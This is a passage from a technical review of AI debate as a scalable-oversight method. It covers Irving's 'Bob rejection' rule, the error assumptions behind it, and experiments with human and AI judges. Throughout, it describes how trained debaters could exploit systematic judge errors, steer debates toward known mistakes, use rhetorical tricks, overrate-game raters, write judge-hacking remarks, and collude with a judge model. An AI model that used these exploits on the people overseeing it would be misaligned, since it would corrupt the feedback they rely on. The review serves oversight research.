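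Several proposed remedies work only when judges make different mistakes. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. *Cognitive Science*, another of AISI's lists of open problems, asks whether it would help to give confident raters more weight, pool many raters' answers, or let raters talk before they decide. These methods could help if people who are right tend to be surer than people who are wrong, but they could make judgments worse if nearly everyone is confidently wrong.

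Doubly-efficient debate also relies on repetition. In the model as Holland and colleagues describe it, the answers to a repeated question are independent. Averaging them shows what share of people see a flaw in a study, but not whether the flaw is real.

Systematic errors are also easier to exploit than random ones, because a model can learn to predict them. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares a model in training to a student with a less intelligent teacher, who can learn to write answers that earn high grades even when the student knows they are flawed. In the formal version, R is the reward that human raters give and R* is the reward that a correct answer deserves. A model that can predict the difference between R and R* can learn to produce answers that people overrate.

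### When the full computation is already wrong

Irving's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* separates the human oracle, H, from the full computation that debate replaces, M. H turns questions into distributions over answers. M includes the tree of arguments and design choices such as whether debaters may raise counterarguments, when people answer questions and how the judges train. The theory of debate assumes that M(H), the result of running M with H's answers, is safe.

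This assumption covers every kind of human error. Since M can only query H, M has to overcome any mistakes in the answers. It can overcome random errors by repeating the same query enough times. For systematic errors, it has to find other queries that people answer correctly and that still lead to the right conclusion.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new test would catch an AI system that hides its aims. For each trick the system might try, the procedure M asks people whether the test would detect it. People are too optimistic about such tests and always say yes, so M wrongly concludes that the test is reliable. A debate that reproduces M(H) perfectly will give the same wrong answer. M might do better by asking how often similar tests had missed failures that researchers planted, since people can look that up. But M's designer would first have to know that people are too optimistic.

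Irving made the same point in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about prover-estimator debate. He was particularly worried about optimism, because many organizations plan to use scalable oversight to automate safety research and "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work."

### Errors in unknown places

Designing an M that can overcome every human error is a lot to ask. Irving therefore starts with a less robust computation, N, which would be safe if people made no mistakes, or perhaps only random ones. With real people, N is unsafe. The task is to find a protocol that makes up for this, given some limit on how often people are wrong. He proposes this limit:

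H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions x drawn from μ.

Here μ is a probability distribution over questions. If μ gives equal weight to a million questions and ε is 1%, people may be wrong about 10,000 of them, and nobody knows which. Irving hopes researchers can handle errors by other means when they know which kinds of questions people get wrong. For example, if people reliably misjudge a certain kind of probability problem, the debaters could use a calculator.

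He wants an assumption about people that is plausible from the start, can be tested in experiments and can be used in a proof. Finding one is therefore a problem for cognitive scientists as well as theorists.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, ε is instead the share of wrong answers in the record of a single computation. In the three-level tree with 99 subclaims per claim, an ε of 1% allows about 9,700 wrong answers among the 970,299 leaves. Under Irving's assumption, every leaf could be wrong, provided that those questions together make up no more than 1% of μ.

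### Letting Bob overwrite the answers

Irving builds the limit into the debate with a rule he calls Bob rejection.

1. Bob chooses a set of questions to reject. Formally, he picks a function R that returns 1 for a rejected question and 0 for any other.
2. A question drawn from μ may fall in this set with probability at most ε.
3. Whenever the debate needs the human answer to a rejected question, Bob can replace it with any answer he likes.

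Suppose Alice's claim is false, but N would accept it because of human mistakes. If people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, all their mistakes fit into the set Bob may reject. He rejects those questions and supplies the right answers, without having to convince anyone that people were wrong. N would then reach the correct verdict, so Alice loses.

This makes it harder for an honest Alice to win, because a dishonest Bob can use the same ability to replace right answers with wrong ones. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if her argument still holds under every set of changes Bob is allowed to make.

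In the three-level tree, 66 of the 99 subclaims under each true claim support it, and 4,913 well-placed changes at the leaves are enough to overturn the conclusion. Whether Bob can make that many changes depends on both ε and μ.

| Questions that μ covers, with equal weight | ε | Answers Bob may overwrite | Does Alice's argument survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 970,299 leaves | 1% | 9,702 | No |
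| The 970,299 leaves | 0.4% | 3,881 | Yes |
| 100 million questions, including the leaves | 0.4% | 400,000 | No |

The second row assumes that people answer all the leaves correctly. If they also make 3,881 mistakes, all against Alice, Bob needs only 1,032 changes. To be sure of winning, Alice needs ε to be at most about 0.25%, so that the human errors and Bob's changes together stay below 4,913.

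### A frozen copy of Bob

Bob can't write down his set of rejected questions. If questions are 100 bits long, he would have to mark each of the 2^100 possible questions as rejected or not. He also should not decide as he goes along, because he could then reject whatever question came up without ever having to show that his choices stay within ε.

Irving's solution borrows the idea of a saved copy from cross-examination.

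1. The debaters receive the question.
2. The protocol saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff. Asked about any other question, Cliff says whether to reject the human answer to it. He returns to his saved state after each reply, so he cannot adapt to earlier ones.
3. To check that Cliff does not reject too much, the protocol draws sample questions from μ and puts them to him. If he rejects 3% of questions when the limit is 1%, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 30 rejections instead of 10.
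4. Alice and Bob debate. If they reach a question that Cliff rejects, Bob chooses the answer.

Cliff therefore replaces the enormous list. His decisions do not depend on the course of the debate, and both debaters can predict them because both continue from the point where the protocol saved him.

The protocol saves Cliff before Alice has made her argument, so he has to find errors in human judgment without the help of the debate. Suppose a debate comes down to whether 40 patients are enough for a drug trial. People say yes, but they are wrong because of the way the researchers chose the patients. Bob may work this out only after several rounds of questions about the trial. Cliff has to recognize the problem without those rounds, and do the same for every other question that Alice's arguments might reach. If he misses it, Bob has to accept the human answer.

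Irving suggests that it might be possible to build Cliff gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but he does not know how. Bob's limit of ε applies to the whole tree, so he would have to share it among the branches, and the protocol would need a rule for working out how much of it each branch had used. The same question may also come up in different branches. If the human answer about the drug trial were rejected in one branch and accepted in another, the question would have two answers.

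### Ordinary questions and the questions debaters choose

The rule also does not specify μ. Irving considers two candidates: the natural distribution, which covers questions that people normally receive, and the induced distribution, which covers the questions that reach people at the end of debates between trained debaters.

Human judges' error rate on ordinary questions can be very different from their error rate in debates. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common ordinary questions and judges get 100 of them wrong, an error rate of 1%. Debaters who have learned to win may steer every debate toward those 100 questions, and the same judges will then be wrong every time. Irving concludes that a low error rate on ordinary questions does not make debate safe.

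How much a human judge's error rate can rise in debates depends on how strongly the debaters favor certain questions. If no question comes up more than five times as often in debates as in ordinary life, a 1% error rate can rise to at most 5%. If some questions come up 100 times as often, the error rate can reach 100%. Nobody has shown that trained debaters would stay within any such limit, and training rewards them for finding questions that help them win.

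Irving told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that a similar effect occurs in Go. A model that trains only against an opponent of fixed strength finds moves that beat that opponent, but it becomes a bad player and loses badly to a strong one. Irving, a former strong amateur, said the same thing happens to him when he plays too many weak opponents.

With unlimited debaters, Bob rejection would in principle protect against this steering if μ is the natural distribution. The 100 questions that people get wrong make up 1% of μ, so Bob can overwrite the answers to all of them, however often the debate reaches them. But he can also overwrite the answers to questions that people hardly ever receive, because these have almost no weight in μ. Many useful debates end in such questions. For example, Alice's case may depend on the version number of an obscure software library, and Bob can change the answer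 to that question.

Using the induced distribution would make it harder for Bob to do this, because his limit would apply to the questions that debates reach. Researchers can also observe this distribution by running the trained debaters, whereas they may not know the natural one. But the assumption about people could then be false. If the debaters have steered every debate into the judge's mistakes, the error rate on the induced distribution is 100%. Even if researchers measured a low rate, further training could change which questions the debaters reach and make the measurement out of date.

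### How to choose ε

In a comment on the post, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked how anyone could decide what ε should be. Irving wanted an assumption that experiments could check, but for many questions a debate would ask people, there is no other source of correct answers to compare theirs with.

Irving offered two approaches. The first is to have a team of experts with plenty of time answer some of the same questions as the usual judges, and to use the disagreements to roughly estimate ε. This requires knowing μ, which Irving said is hard. It also misses any mistake that the experts share with the judges. If the two groups disagree on eight of 1,000 questions, the judges' true error rate could be 0.8%, but it could also be 5%.

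Buhl and colleagues face the same problem in their safety case. They would run trial debates and compare human judgments with known answers in fields like mathematics, but people may be less accurate in fields where nobody can check the answers. In those fields, researchers could look for known biases but would miss unknown ones. Buhl and colleagues also leave open how low the systematic error would have to be.

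They also need to measure the accuracy of the model that imitates human judges, because it would give most of the verdicts in training and may not be accurate enough even if people are. Their main concern is that this judge model could deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. They suggest testing whether it is capable of such deception, but are unsure whether this approach would work for a very capable judge model.

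Irving's other approach is to set ε as high as possible while keeping the system useful. Developers would choose a task, such as AI safety research, raise ε until the system stopped making progress, and then lower ε a little. Irving said this option "isn't amazing", but he expects developers will have to set many safety parameters this way if stricter settings make a system less capable.

This would give Bob as much power as the task allows, which may still be too little. If people are wrong 3% of the time and the system stops being useful when ε passes 1%, developers would set ε just below 1%. The system would appear to work well, and the procedure would not reveal the other two percentage points of human error.

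### The halting oracle

Wei Dai also asked which questions have arguments that can survive Bob's changes, and gave an analogy suggesting that very few may. The analogy replaces the human oracle with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program will eventually stop, which no real program can do. The debate is about whether a particular program, T, stops, and μ gives every program equal weight.

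The programs whose behavior bears on T are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can overwrite every relevant answer. Alice can then win only if she can prove what T does without the oracle. Wei Dai asked whether Bob gets to choose his set after hearing the question. In the version with Cliff he does, since the protocol saves Cliff after the debaters receive the question.

Irving replied only to the question about setting ε. The analogy is weaker when μ concentrates on the questions an argument uses, and strongest when μ covers a vast number of unrelated questions, where even a small ε lets Bob overwrite everything that matters (last row of the table).

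Fractional block sensitivity shows how much a well-chosen μ can help. Alice's argument survives if every set of answers that would overturn it has a weight of more than ε under μ. Bob faces a similar problem in the protocol of Li and colleagues, where he spreads his checks to hit every sensitive block. A suitable μ therefore exists exactly when the ρ of the whole tree is below 1/ε. For the tree with three levels, ρ is about 58, so a suitable μ exists for an ε of 1%. With a fourth level, ρ rises to about 227, and no μ works at that ε.

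For three levels, the best μ puts all its weight on the 287,496 leaves that support Alice's claim. Developers could not know which leaves these are before she made her argument, and they would need a different μ for every debate. They would also need evidence that people judge at least 99% of those leaves correctly in each debate. A single broad distribution would be far easier to study, but it would let Bob overwrite everything.

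### A judge who responds to tone

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, described a judge who always rates claims with a positive tone as probable and claims with a negative tone as improbable. Steiner thought Alice, the prover, would dominate a prover-estimator debate in front of such a judge, because she writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue.

For example, suppose the debate is about whether a safety filter blocks 90% of attacks. Bob knows that it does and gives the claim a probability of 95%. Alice restates it as the subclaim "The filter lets one attack in ten through." The two claims are equivalent, so Bob must also give the subclaim 95% to be consistent. Alice then says that this is too high, and the judge, who dislikes the negative wording, agrees with her. If Bob anticipates the judge and gives the subclaim 5%, he contradicts his first estimate, and Alice wins the bet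 on his consistency. If he had started with a low probability, she could have chosen positive wording instead.

Steiner considered whether Bob could defend himself by predicting and reporting the judge's probabilities. This fails because the judge's probabilities contradict each other, and Alice can always lead Bob to a contradiction.

Bob rejection would probably not help much either. Emotional wording is so common that a judge like this would be wrong about far more than 1% of ordinary questions. But because we know where this error occurs, other remedies are possible. For example, a protocol could have a separate model rewrite each claim in neutral words, although the rewriting could introduce new errors.

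Roger Dearnaley, commenting on Irving's post, argued that the field needs a much more detailed theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or stressed, when they are less skilled, and when the task is harder. Some of these factors produce mostly random errors, but manipulation, such as flattery, can produce errors in a direction the manipulator chooses.

A single ε hides these differences. If tired judges are wrong 4% of the time and rested ones 0.5%, the average depends on the time of day, and better working hours might help more than a new protocol. Flattery is harder to deal with because the debaters control it. In Irving's model, a flattering question is a different question from a plain one, and people may rarely encounter such questions outside a debate. If so, an error rate measured on ordinary questions would be a poor guide to how people respond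 to flattering ones.

### When Bob's computing power is limited

The result for Bob rejection assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. If Bob's computing power is limited, he can reject only sets he can describe efficiently. For example, he could reject every question about a certain dataset, because that rule is short. To reject 4,913 leaves scattered through the tree without a pattern, he would have to find them all and have room to list them.

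Alice's limits may partly offset this. To exploit a human error on purpose, she has to know where it is, and an equally capable Bob should be able to recognize it too. But she might also win through errors that neither debater can locate. If people misjudge a few leaves in a huge argument, she could present the argument without knowing which leaves they are, as with an obfuscated argument. Bob would suspect that some answers were wrong but would not know which to reject.

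The debater also needs to have the right answers. A model trained on human writing may have learned the same mistaken beliefs as its judges, in which case it would not correct them.

In May 2025, Irving thought something meaningful could still be proved for limited debaters, though he was not confident. He hoped to combine Bob rejection with the team's forthcoming work on limited computation, which appeared the next month as prover-estimator debate. AISI still lists this combination as an open problem and asks for a version in which Bob can block questions that exploit systematic human bias. Li and colleagues' October 2026 protocol gives Bob no way to challenge the human oracle's answers.

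## Experiments on whether people judge debates as the theory assumes

Debate theory takes the quality of human judgment as given, so only experiments can establish it. Measuring how people judge could also help theorists model that judgment in more detail. Li and colleagues show that protocols cannot become much more efficient while theorists treat it as a black box.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) called for this research. Irving and Askell suspected that debate amplifies the judge's existing tendencies. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone points out the bias would become more accurate, while one who welcomes arguments that flatter the bias would become less accurate. Debate would then work only for judges above some threshold of ability. They called this only an intuition, and did not know whether people are above the threshold.

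AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell suggested using people as the debaters. In one of their informal trials, two debaters saw a photo of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew and one pixel revealed by each debater. The honest debater usually won, but a judge could spoil the game by giving each side 15 seconds to name details, because people find it hard to lie that fast. In another trial, about computer science, a lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding.

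### Four assumptions to test

Debate needs at least four things to be true of its judges, and experiments could test each of them.

| Assumption | Possible experiment | Source of the right answers |
|---|---|---|
| People correctly answer the small questions on which debates end | Collect those questions and give them to ordinary judges | Experts with time to check every step |
| True claims are easier to defend than false ones | Let skilled debaters practice on both sides and count their wins | Puzzles with known solutions, or texts that only the debaters can read |
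| Different judges make different errors | Ask many people the same questions and count the wrong answers to each | The same puzzles and texts |
| People can tell which evidence is independent | Show judges several studies that secretly or openly share a dataset | The experimenters, who wrote the studies |

All four experiments, like attempts to estimate the human error rate ε, can measure accuracy only on questions whose answers someone already knows. Irving and Askell recommended starting with questions that the experimenters can answer and the judges cannot, then testing whether good judges in one field are also good in others. They also warned that the debaters must be skilled, since honesty may win among unpracticed debaters only because nobody has learned to lie well.

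Getting right answers to the small questions takes a lot of work, because an expert has to mark every step of an argument. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five collections of arguments marked this way, including more than 2,000 sentences of surgical reasoning that experts marked individually. The collections also include arguments that correctly call a computer program faulty but give the wrong reason. A judge who accepts one of these reaches the right verdict by luck, and an experiment that records only verdicts would count that as a success. Recchia and colleagues have so far used the collections to test AI models rather than people.

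### When people check an AI system's answer

In some early experiments, people working with an AI system did better than either could alone. In the best-known, a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people chatted with a language model and then answered difficult exam questions. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts for their paper on confirmation bias. They found that people who answered correctly had taken fewer turns in the conversation than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average versus 5.6), and that people who did not talk to the model at all did best.

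This suggests a simple strategy in which the person answers the questions they know and trusts the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and the model is right 70% of the time. On questions with four options, the person alone would score 55% by guessing when they don't know, but the two together would score 82%, even though the person never evaluated an argument. The strategy does better than the model alone only if the person knows the answers to some questions that the model gets wrong.

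The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since people may also have talked longer about harder questions. The pattern did not appear in a second task, where people had five minutes to answer questions about a long story. Recchia and colleagues point out that the strategy would have been useless there, because nobody had time to read the story and learn the answer.

They then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people each answered four hard two-option questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69%, and people who also read a short argument for each option were right 73%.

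In the main experiment, 106 British freelancers each worked on 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they gave a first estimate, saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also received research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

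The suggestions did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, while always accepting the model's answer would have scored 75%. For questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts later judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a layperson toward the right answer.

Doing research also made people more confident in the model's answer when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less than when it was right. One participant found nothing that specifically contradicted the AI and concluded that it must be correct. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. But every participant saw the model's answer before doing the research, so the experiment cannot separate bias from the difficulty of the questions. An unbiased person could also become more confident in a wrong answer if the evidence they found happened to support it.

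Neither experiment tested a real debate with several rounds. They matter for debate mainly because their standard of comparison was open consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for the answer it believes, as a normal assistant would. Most debate experiments instead compare debate with a form of consultancy in which the experimenters assign the answer at random, so the AI system argues for a wrong answer half the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a leading model.

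Averages can also hide opposite effects. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind described experiments in which people rate the accuracy of AI answers with help from an AI fact-checker. Even if this help improves their ratings overall, raters trust the fact-checker too much if they do worse than they would alone when it is wrong. They also trust it too little if they fall short of 100% when it is right. Bridgers's team was comparing ways of presenting the fact-checker's findings, including as a debate, but had no results to report.

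### Debates about facts

After the physics debates at OpenAI, several studies with human judges used reading comprehension. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a long story. A 2023 study by Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text the judges could not see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI debaters also helped human judges in this setting. Debate helped in these experiments partly by giving judges evidence they lacked. Later studies test whether it also helps when judges already have an opinion.

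For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The participants judged 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as whether cloth masks block less than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. Accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% after them. With consultancy, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

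Debate's benefit over consultancy came mainly from judges with mainstream views. They were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while the difference for skeptics was about five points and could be due to chance. Mainstream judges also abandoned a correct answer in only 8.6% of their debates, compared with 22.9% of their consultancy sessions.

The consultancy figures also allow a rough comparison between debate and a normal assistant. Judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the correct answer and about 37% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. At those rates, judges would have been as accurate with a consultant as with debate if the consultant had been right about 70% of the time. Many assistants are more accurate than that on questions of this kind, so the study does not show that debate would improve on asking one.

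In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose topics that few people know well, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend them in three turns of at most 100 words each. About half the judges began with a mistaken view of the general topic. Each person judged only one debate, so earlier debates could not influence them.

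Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, after consultancy. The researchers asked another group about a related statement that the debate had not covered, to see whether people had learned something about the subject as a whole. This group was right 58.4% of the time, which was not clearly better than guessing.

The study's 507 participants were spread over five experiments, and the percentages for debate and consultancy are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 judges. With groups that small, the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The judges in the debate group also started below 50%, so part of their improvement only brought them up to the accuracy expected from guessing. The improvement is statistically significant, so it is reasonable evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but it is weak evidence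 about how reliable judges become.

Confident judges were right more often. In Carro and colleagues' combined data from debates and group discussions, judges were right 61% of the time overall, while the roughly 28% who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time. Training only on confident verdicts would discard most of the data, and debaters might learn to make judges confident for bad reasons.

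### Debates with rhetorical tricks

The debaters in those studies were not trying to exploit particular human weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one side tries to. The experiment used four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges had not read the story.

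The researchers made altered versions of each debate in which one side used one of four tricks:

- anchoring, or relying on the influence of information that the judge heard early on
- logical fallacies, such as presenting only two options when there are more
- unnecessary jargon
- greater length

Each trick helped the honest side in some versions and the dishonest side in others. There were 68 debates, including one unaltered version of each story, and 369 people each judged one.

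The tricks shifted verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. If judges would otherwise have been evenly split, about 59% would choose that side. The separate estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, but there were too few judges to establish the effect of any single trick.

Two features of the design probably make the tricks look more powerful than they would be in a live debate. Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if the trick moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not respond to the trick. In a real debate, Bob could tell the judge that Alice has just presented a false choice.

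Some evidence suggests that pointing out tricks would help. The 88 people who correctly identified the side using a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, they said which side used a trick after giving their verdicts, so some may have rejected a side for other reasons and then been more willing to call it biased.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. But the honest side went first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two, and those two may simply have been harder. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to run each story in both orders.

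If the two pairs of stories had about the same number of judges, overall accuracy was around 52%. Telling the truth therefore raised a debater's chance of winning by only about four points, from 48% to 52%, while using a trick raised it by more than eight. Training a debater on these verdicts would reward using tricks more than telling the truth. But the four-point figure is uncertain, and Liu and colleagues chose the innocent suspect whom readers of each story found most suspicious.

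### Comparing the results

The titles of the two October 2026 papers seem to contradict each other, but the studies measured different things.

| | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Claims about COVID-19 | Unfamiliar science and technology | Four detective stories |
| Human judges | 68, several debates each | 507 in five experiments, one debate each | 369, one debate each |
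| What the debaters did | Argued assigned sides with sources | Argued assigned sides | Argued assigned sides, some with a trick |
| Measure | Accuracy before and after | Accuracy before and after | Shift toward the side using a trick |
| Main result | 63.2% to 70.1% | 41.3% to 57.6% | 8.6 points |

Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate. Liu and colleagues compared people who read different versions of a debate, and found that verdicts depend on presentation as well as evidence. They did not ask for a verdict beforehand, so their study cannot show whether debate helps. Debate can move people toward the truth on average while a skilled liar moves some of them back. If a trick set the honest side back by 8.6 points in Carro and colleagues' debates, it would undo about half of the 16-point improvement.

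Judges reading about supersonic aircraft could compare the arguments with what they knew about the world, while judges reading a detective debate knew only what the debaters told them and could not look anything up. Irving and Askell thought a useful test needs at least some facts that the judge can check.

None of these studies closely resembles the debates in the theorems. Their judges read a whole exchange and picked a winner, whereas in the recursive protocols the debaters narrow the dispute until the judge has one small question to answer. People may be much better at checking a version number or a single step of a calculation than at weighing two speeches, or they may be worse, because a small question comes without its context. So there is still hardly any direct evidence about the first assumption in the list, on which all the proofs depend.

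The debaters also argued for fixed answers and were not trained against these judges. Carro and colleagues note that their results therefore describe average cases, while a debater trained to win would look for the worst ones. An experiment on the worst cases would have to reward debaters for winning, train them until they stopped improving, and then measure how often the correct answer won.

### Panels of judges

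According to Carro and colleagues, the 2026 paper *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, argues that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. The paper proposes diverse juries as a possible defense, because an argument that exploits one juror's error might not work on the others. This defense will help only if the jurors make different errors.

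One could test this by asking 100 people the same large set of questions. If everyone has an independent 40% chance of being wrong on each question, between 30 and 50 people will be wrong on almost every question. If instead 5 are wrong on some questions and 90 on others, their errors are correlated. Liu and colleagues have released their participants' answers, including about 20 verdicts on each unaltered debate, so a small version of this analysis is already possible.

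Carro and colleagues tested panels directly. They combined the verdicts of people who had judged the same subject, first by majority vote and then by a vote that gave confident judges more weight. They also had groups of two to four people discuss the debate for up to ten minutes, and had some people discuss it with two AI models.

| Method | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
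|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Voting produced the largest gains and the highest final accuracy, but most of the improvement probably came from the debate itself. Individual judges in the same data were right 61% of the time after the debate, so majority voting added only about one point. If their errors had been independent, panels of three would have been right about 67% of the time. The shortfall may mean the judges tended to make the same errors, but the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 72 panels, which is too few to tell. Discussion produced no measurable gain in either kind of group.

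The effect of shared errors was clearer in panels of AI judges. Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 either a true or a false belief about the subject. When most of a panel held the false belief, voting preserved the mistake, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When the judges had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority often gave in to the majority, and more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

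In seven-judge panels made up of different models, by contrast, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, and minority judges were more likely to switch when they were wrong. The researchers also assigned these judges different personal backgrounds, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped. They did not test voting in diverse panels.

### Replacing people with a model

Training may take far more verdicts than people can provide, so developers would have a model imitate human judges. Experiments often use models as judges too. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models in place of people. Whether this is reasonable depends on how closely the models' judgments match human ones, and comparisons so far have given conflicting results.

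Khan and colleagues found that people judged better than AI models under every set of rules tested. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study, people and an ordinary AI judge were about equally accurate after debates, at 70.1% and 69.8%. AI judges told to play people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

Carro and colleagues found that debate improved people's judgments but had mixed effects on AI judges. Among AI judges with no assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79% (which could be chance), and that of the small model Gemma-3-4b fell from 72% to 48%. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly less accurate when it was assigned a false belief about the subject and slightly more accurate when the belief was true.

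Part of the difference probably arises because the larger models' training data most likely included the relevant facts, so a debate gave them less new information than it gave people. Being instructed to hold a false belief is also different from holding one. The prompt told the models to answer from the assigned viewpoint but to change their position if the arguments were strong enough, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have interpreted these instructions as contradictory.

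AI judges may also need debaters who know substantially more than they do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges on problems with checkable answers. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped in those tests only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A model can judge more accurately than people and still predict their verdicts poorly. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time will agree on only 58% of yes-or-no questions if their errors are unrelated. Researchers who want to predict human verdicts therefore have to compare answers question by question, not just average accuracy. Using the AI judges that scored 78.5% as stand-ins for people would overstate how accurately people judge.

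The comparison also has to cover the arguments that trained debaters will use. A judge model can match people on ordinary arguments and still have weaknesses that people do not share, and training debaters against it will tend to expose them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model that only had to persuade an AI judge learned to write remarks such as "The judge is convinced", which a person might find ridiculous.

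The forum proposal *Can we trust the judge?* suggests a more detailed way to compare judges. They would rate every subclaim in a debate, and researchers would calculate a standard measure from psychology:

d′ = z(share of true subclaims accepted) − z(share of false subclaims accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. A judge who accepts 90% of true subclaims and 50% of false ones has a d′ of about 1.28, and so does a judge who accepts 50% of true ones and 10% of false ones. They are equally good at telling true from false, but the first accepts half of the false subclaims, which threatens what the proofs call soundness, while the second rejects half of the true ones, which threatens completeness. Researchers therefore need to report both percentages as well as d′.

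The same proposal includes training a third model on data from psychology experiments to flag subclaims likely to exploit human biases. Its author doubts whether a model that predicts people's choices in gambling tasks and logic puzzles could recognize subtle manipulation in a long argument. The model could miss real manipulation or flag harmless claims, and nobody had tested it when the proposal was written.

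### Questions for cognitive science

AISI's list of cognitive science problems builds on Irving and Askell's. The experiments by Carro and colleagues provide early answers to its questions about confidence, pooling and discussion. Several others remain open:

- Does more time to reflect improve judgments enough to make up for collecting fewer of them?
- Can laypeople recognize a trustworthy expert argument from its tone or precision, and do the same cues work for AI systems?
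- Which questions should judges ask a stronger model to find out whether it is right?
- When judges have weaker AI assistants, do they ignore them or follow them too closely?

The second question is especially difficult for debate because tone and precision can help a judge only as long as dishonest debaters do not copy them, and debaters trained to win have a strong incentive to do so.

AISI also wants researchers to test prover-estimator debate with people. It asks whether cross-examination still helps, since the debates that Michael and colleagues ran in 2023 did not include it. An exact test of cross-examination is impossible with people, because nobody can restore a human debater to an earlier state of mind.

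Some of the same researchers have set out a broader program. In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues identify five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgment, conflicting values, limited attention, difficulty imagining alternatives, and lack of expertise. Voudouris and colleagues also ask what human feedback measures in their proposal for a 2026 workshop, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*. Psychologists have known for decades that adding an irrelevant option can change which of two others people prefer, but researchers have rarely checked for such effects when people evaluate long AI answers.

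AISI's list also includes making small changes to a debate and measuring how much the verdict changes. This would test stability without a proof, and a similar experiment could test whether judges recognize dependent evidence, which none of the recent studies examined. Researchers could show people the nine favorable drug trials from the earlier example and tell half of them about the shared, possibly faulty blood pressure monitor. Since the researchers choose the error rates, they can calculate how confident each group should be. With the earlier rates, people who know about the monitor should be about 75% sure that the drug works, and people who have good reason to think the trials are independent should be almost certain. If both groups report the same confidence, the judges are ignoring the shared fault even when told about it.

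## Approximate equilibria and imperfect play

Even if human judges were perfectly reliable, training would not produce perfect debaters. It stops after a limited number of debates, when each debater has usually still not learned some better strategy. A theorem about perfect play is therefore useful only if its conclusion still roughly holds for players who fall slightly short. The conclusion can fail for such players, because a debater can come very close to the best possible win rate and still give many wrong answers.

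Theorists describe near-perfect play as an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater can gain more than a small specified amount, called its slack, by changing only its own strategy. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. If Alice wins 99.7% of her debates against Bob, and her best strategy against his current one would win 99.8%, her slack is 0.001.

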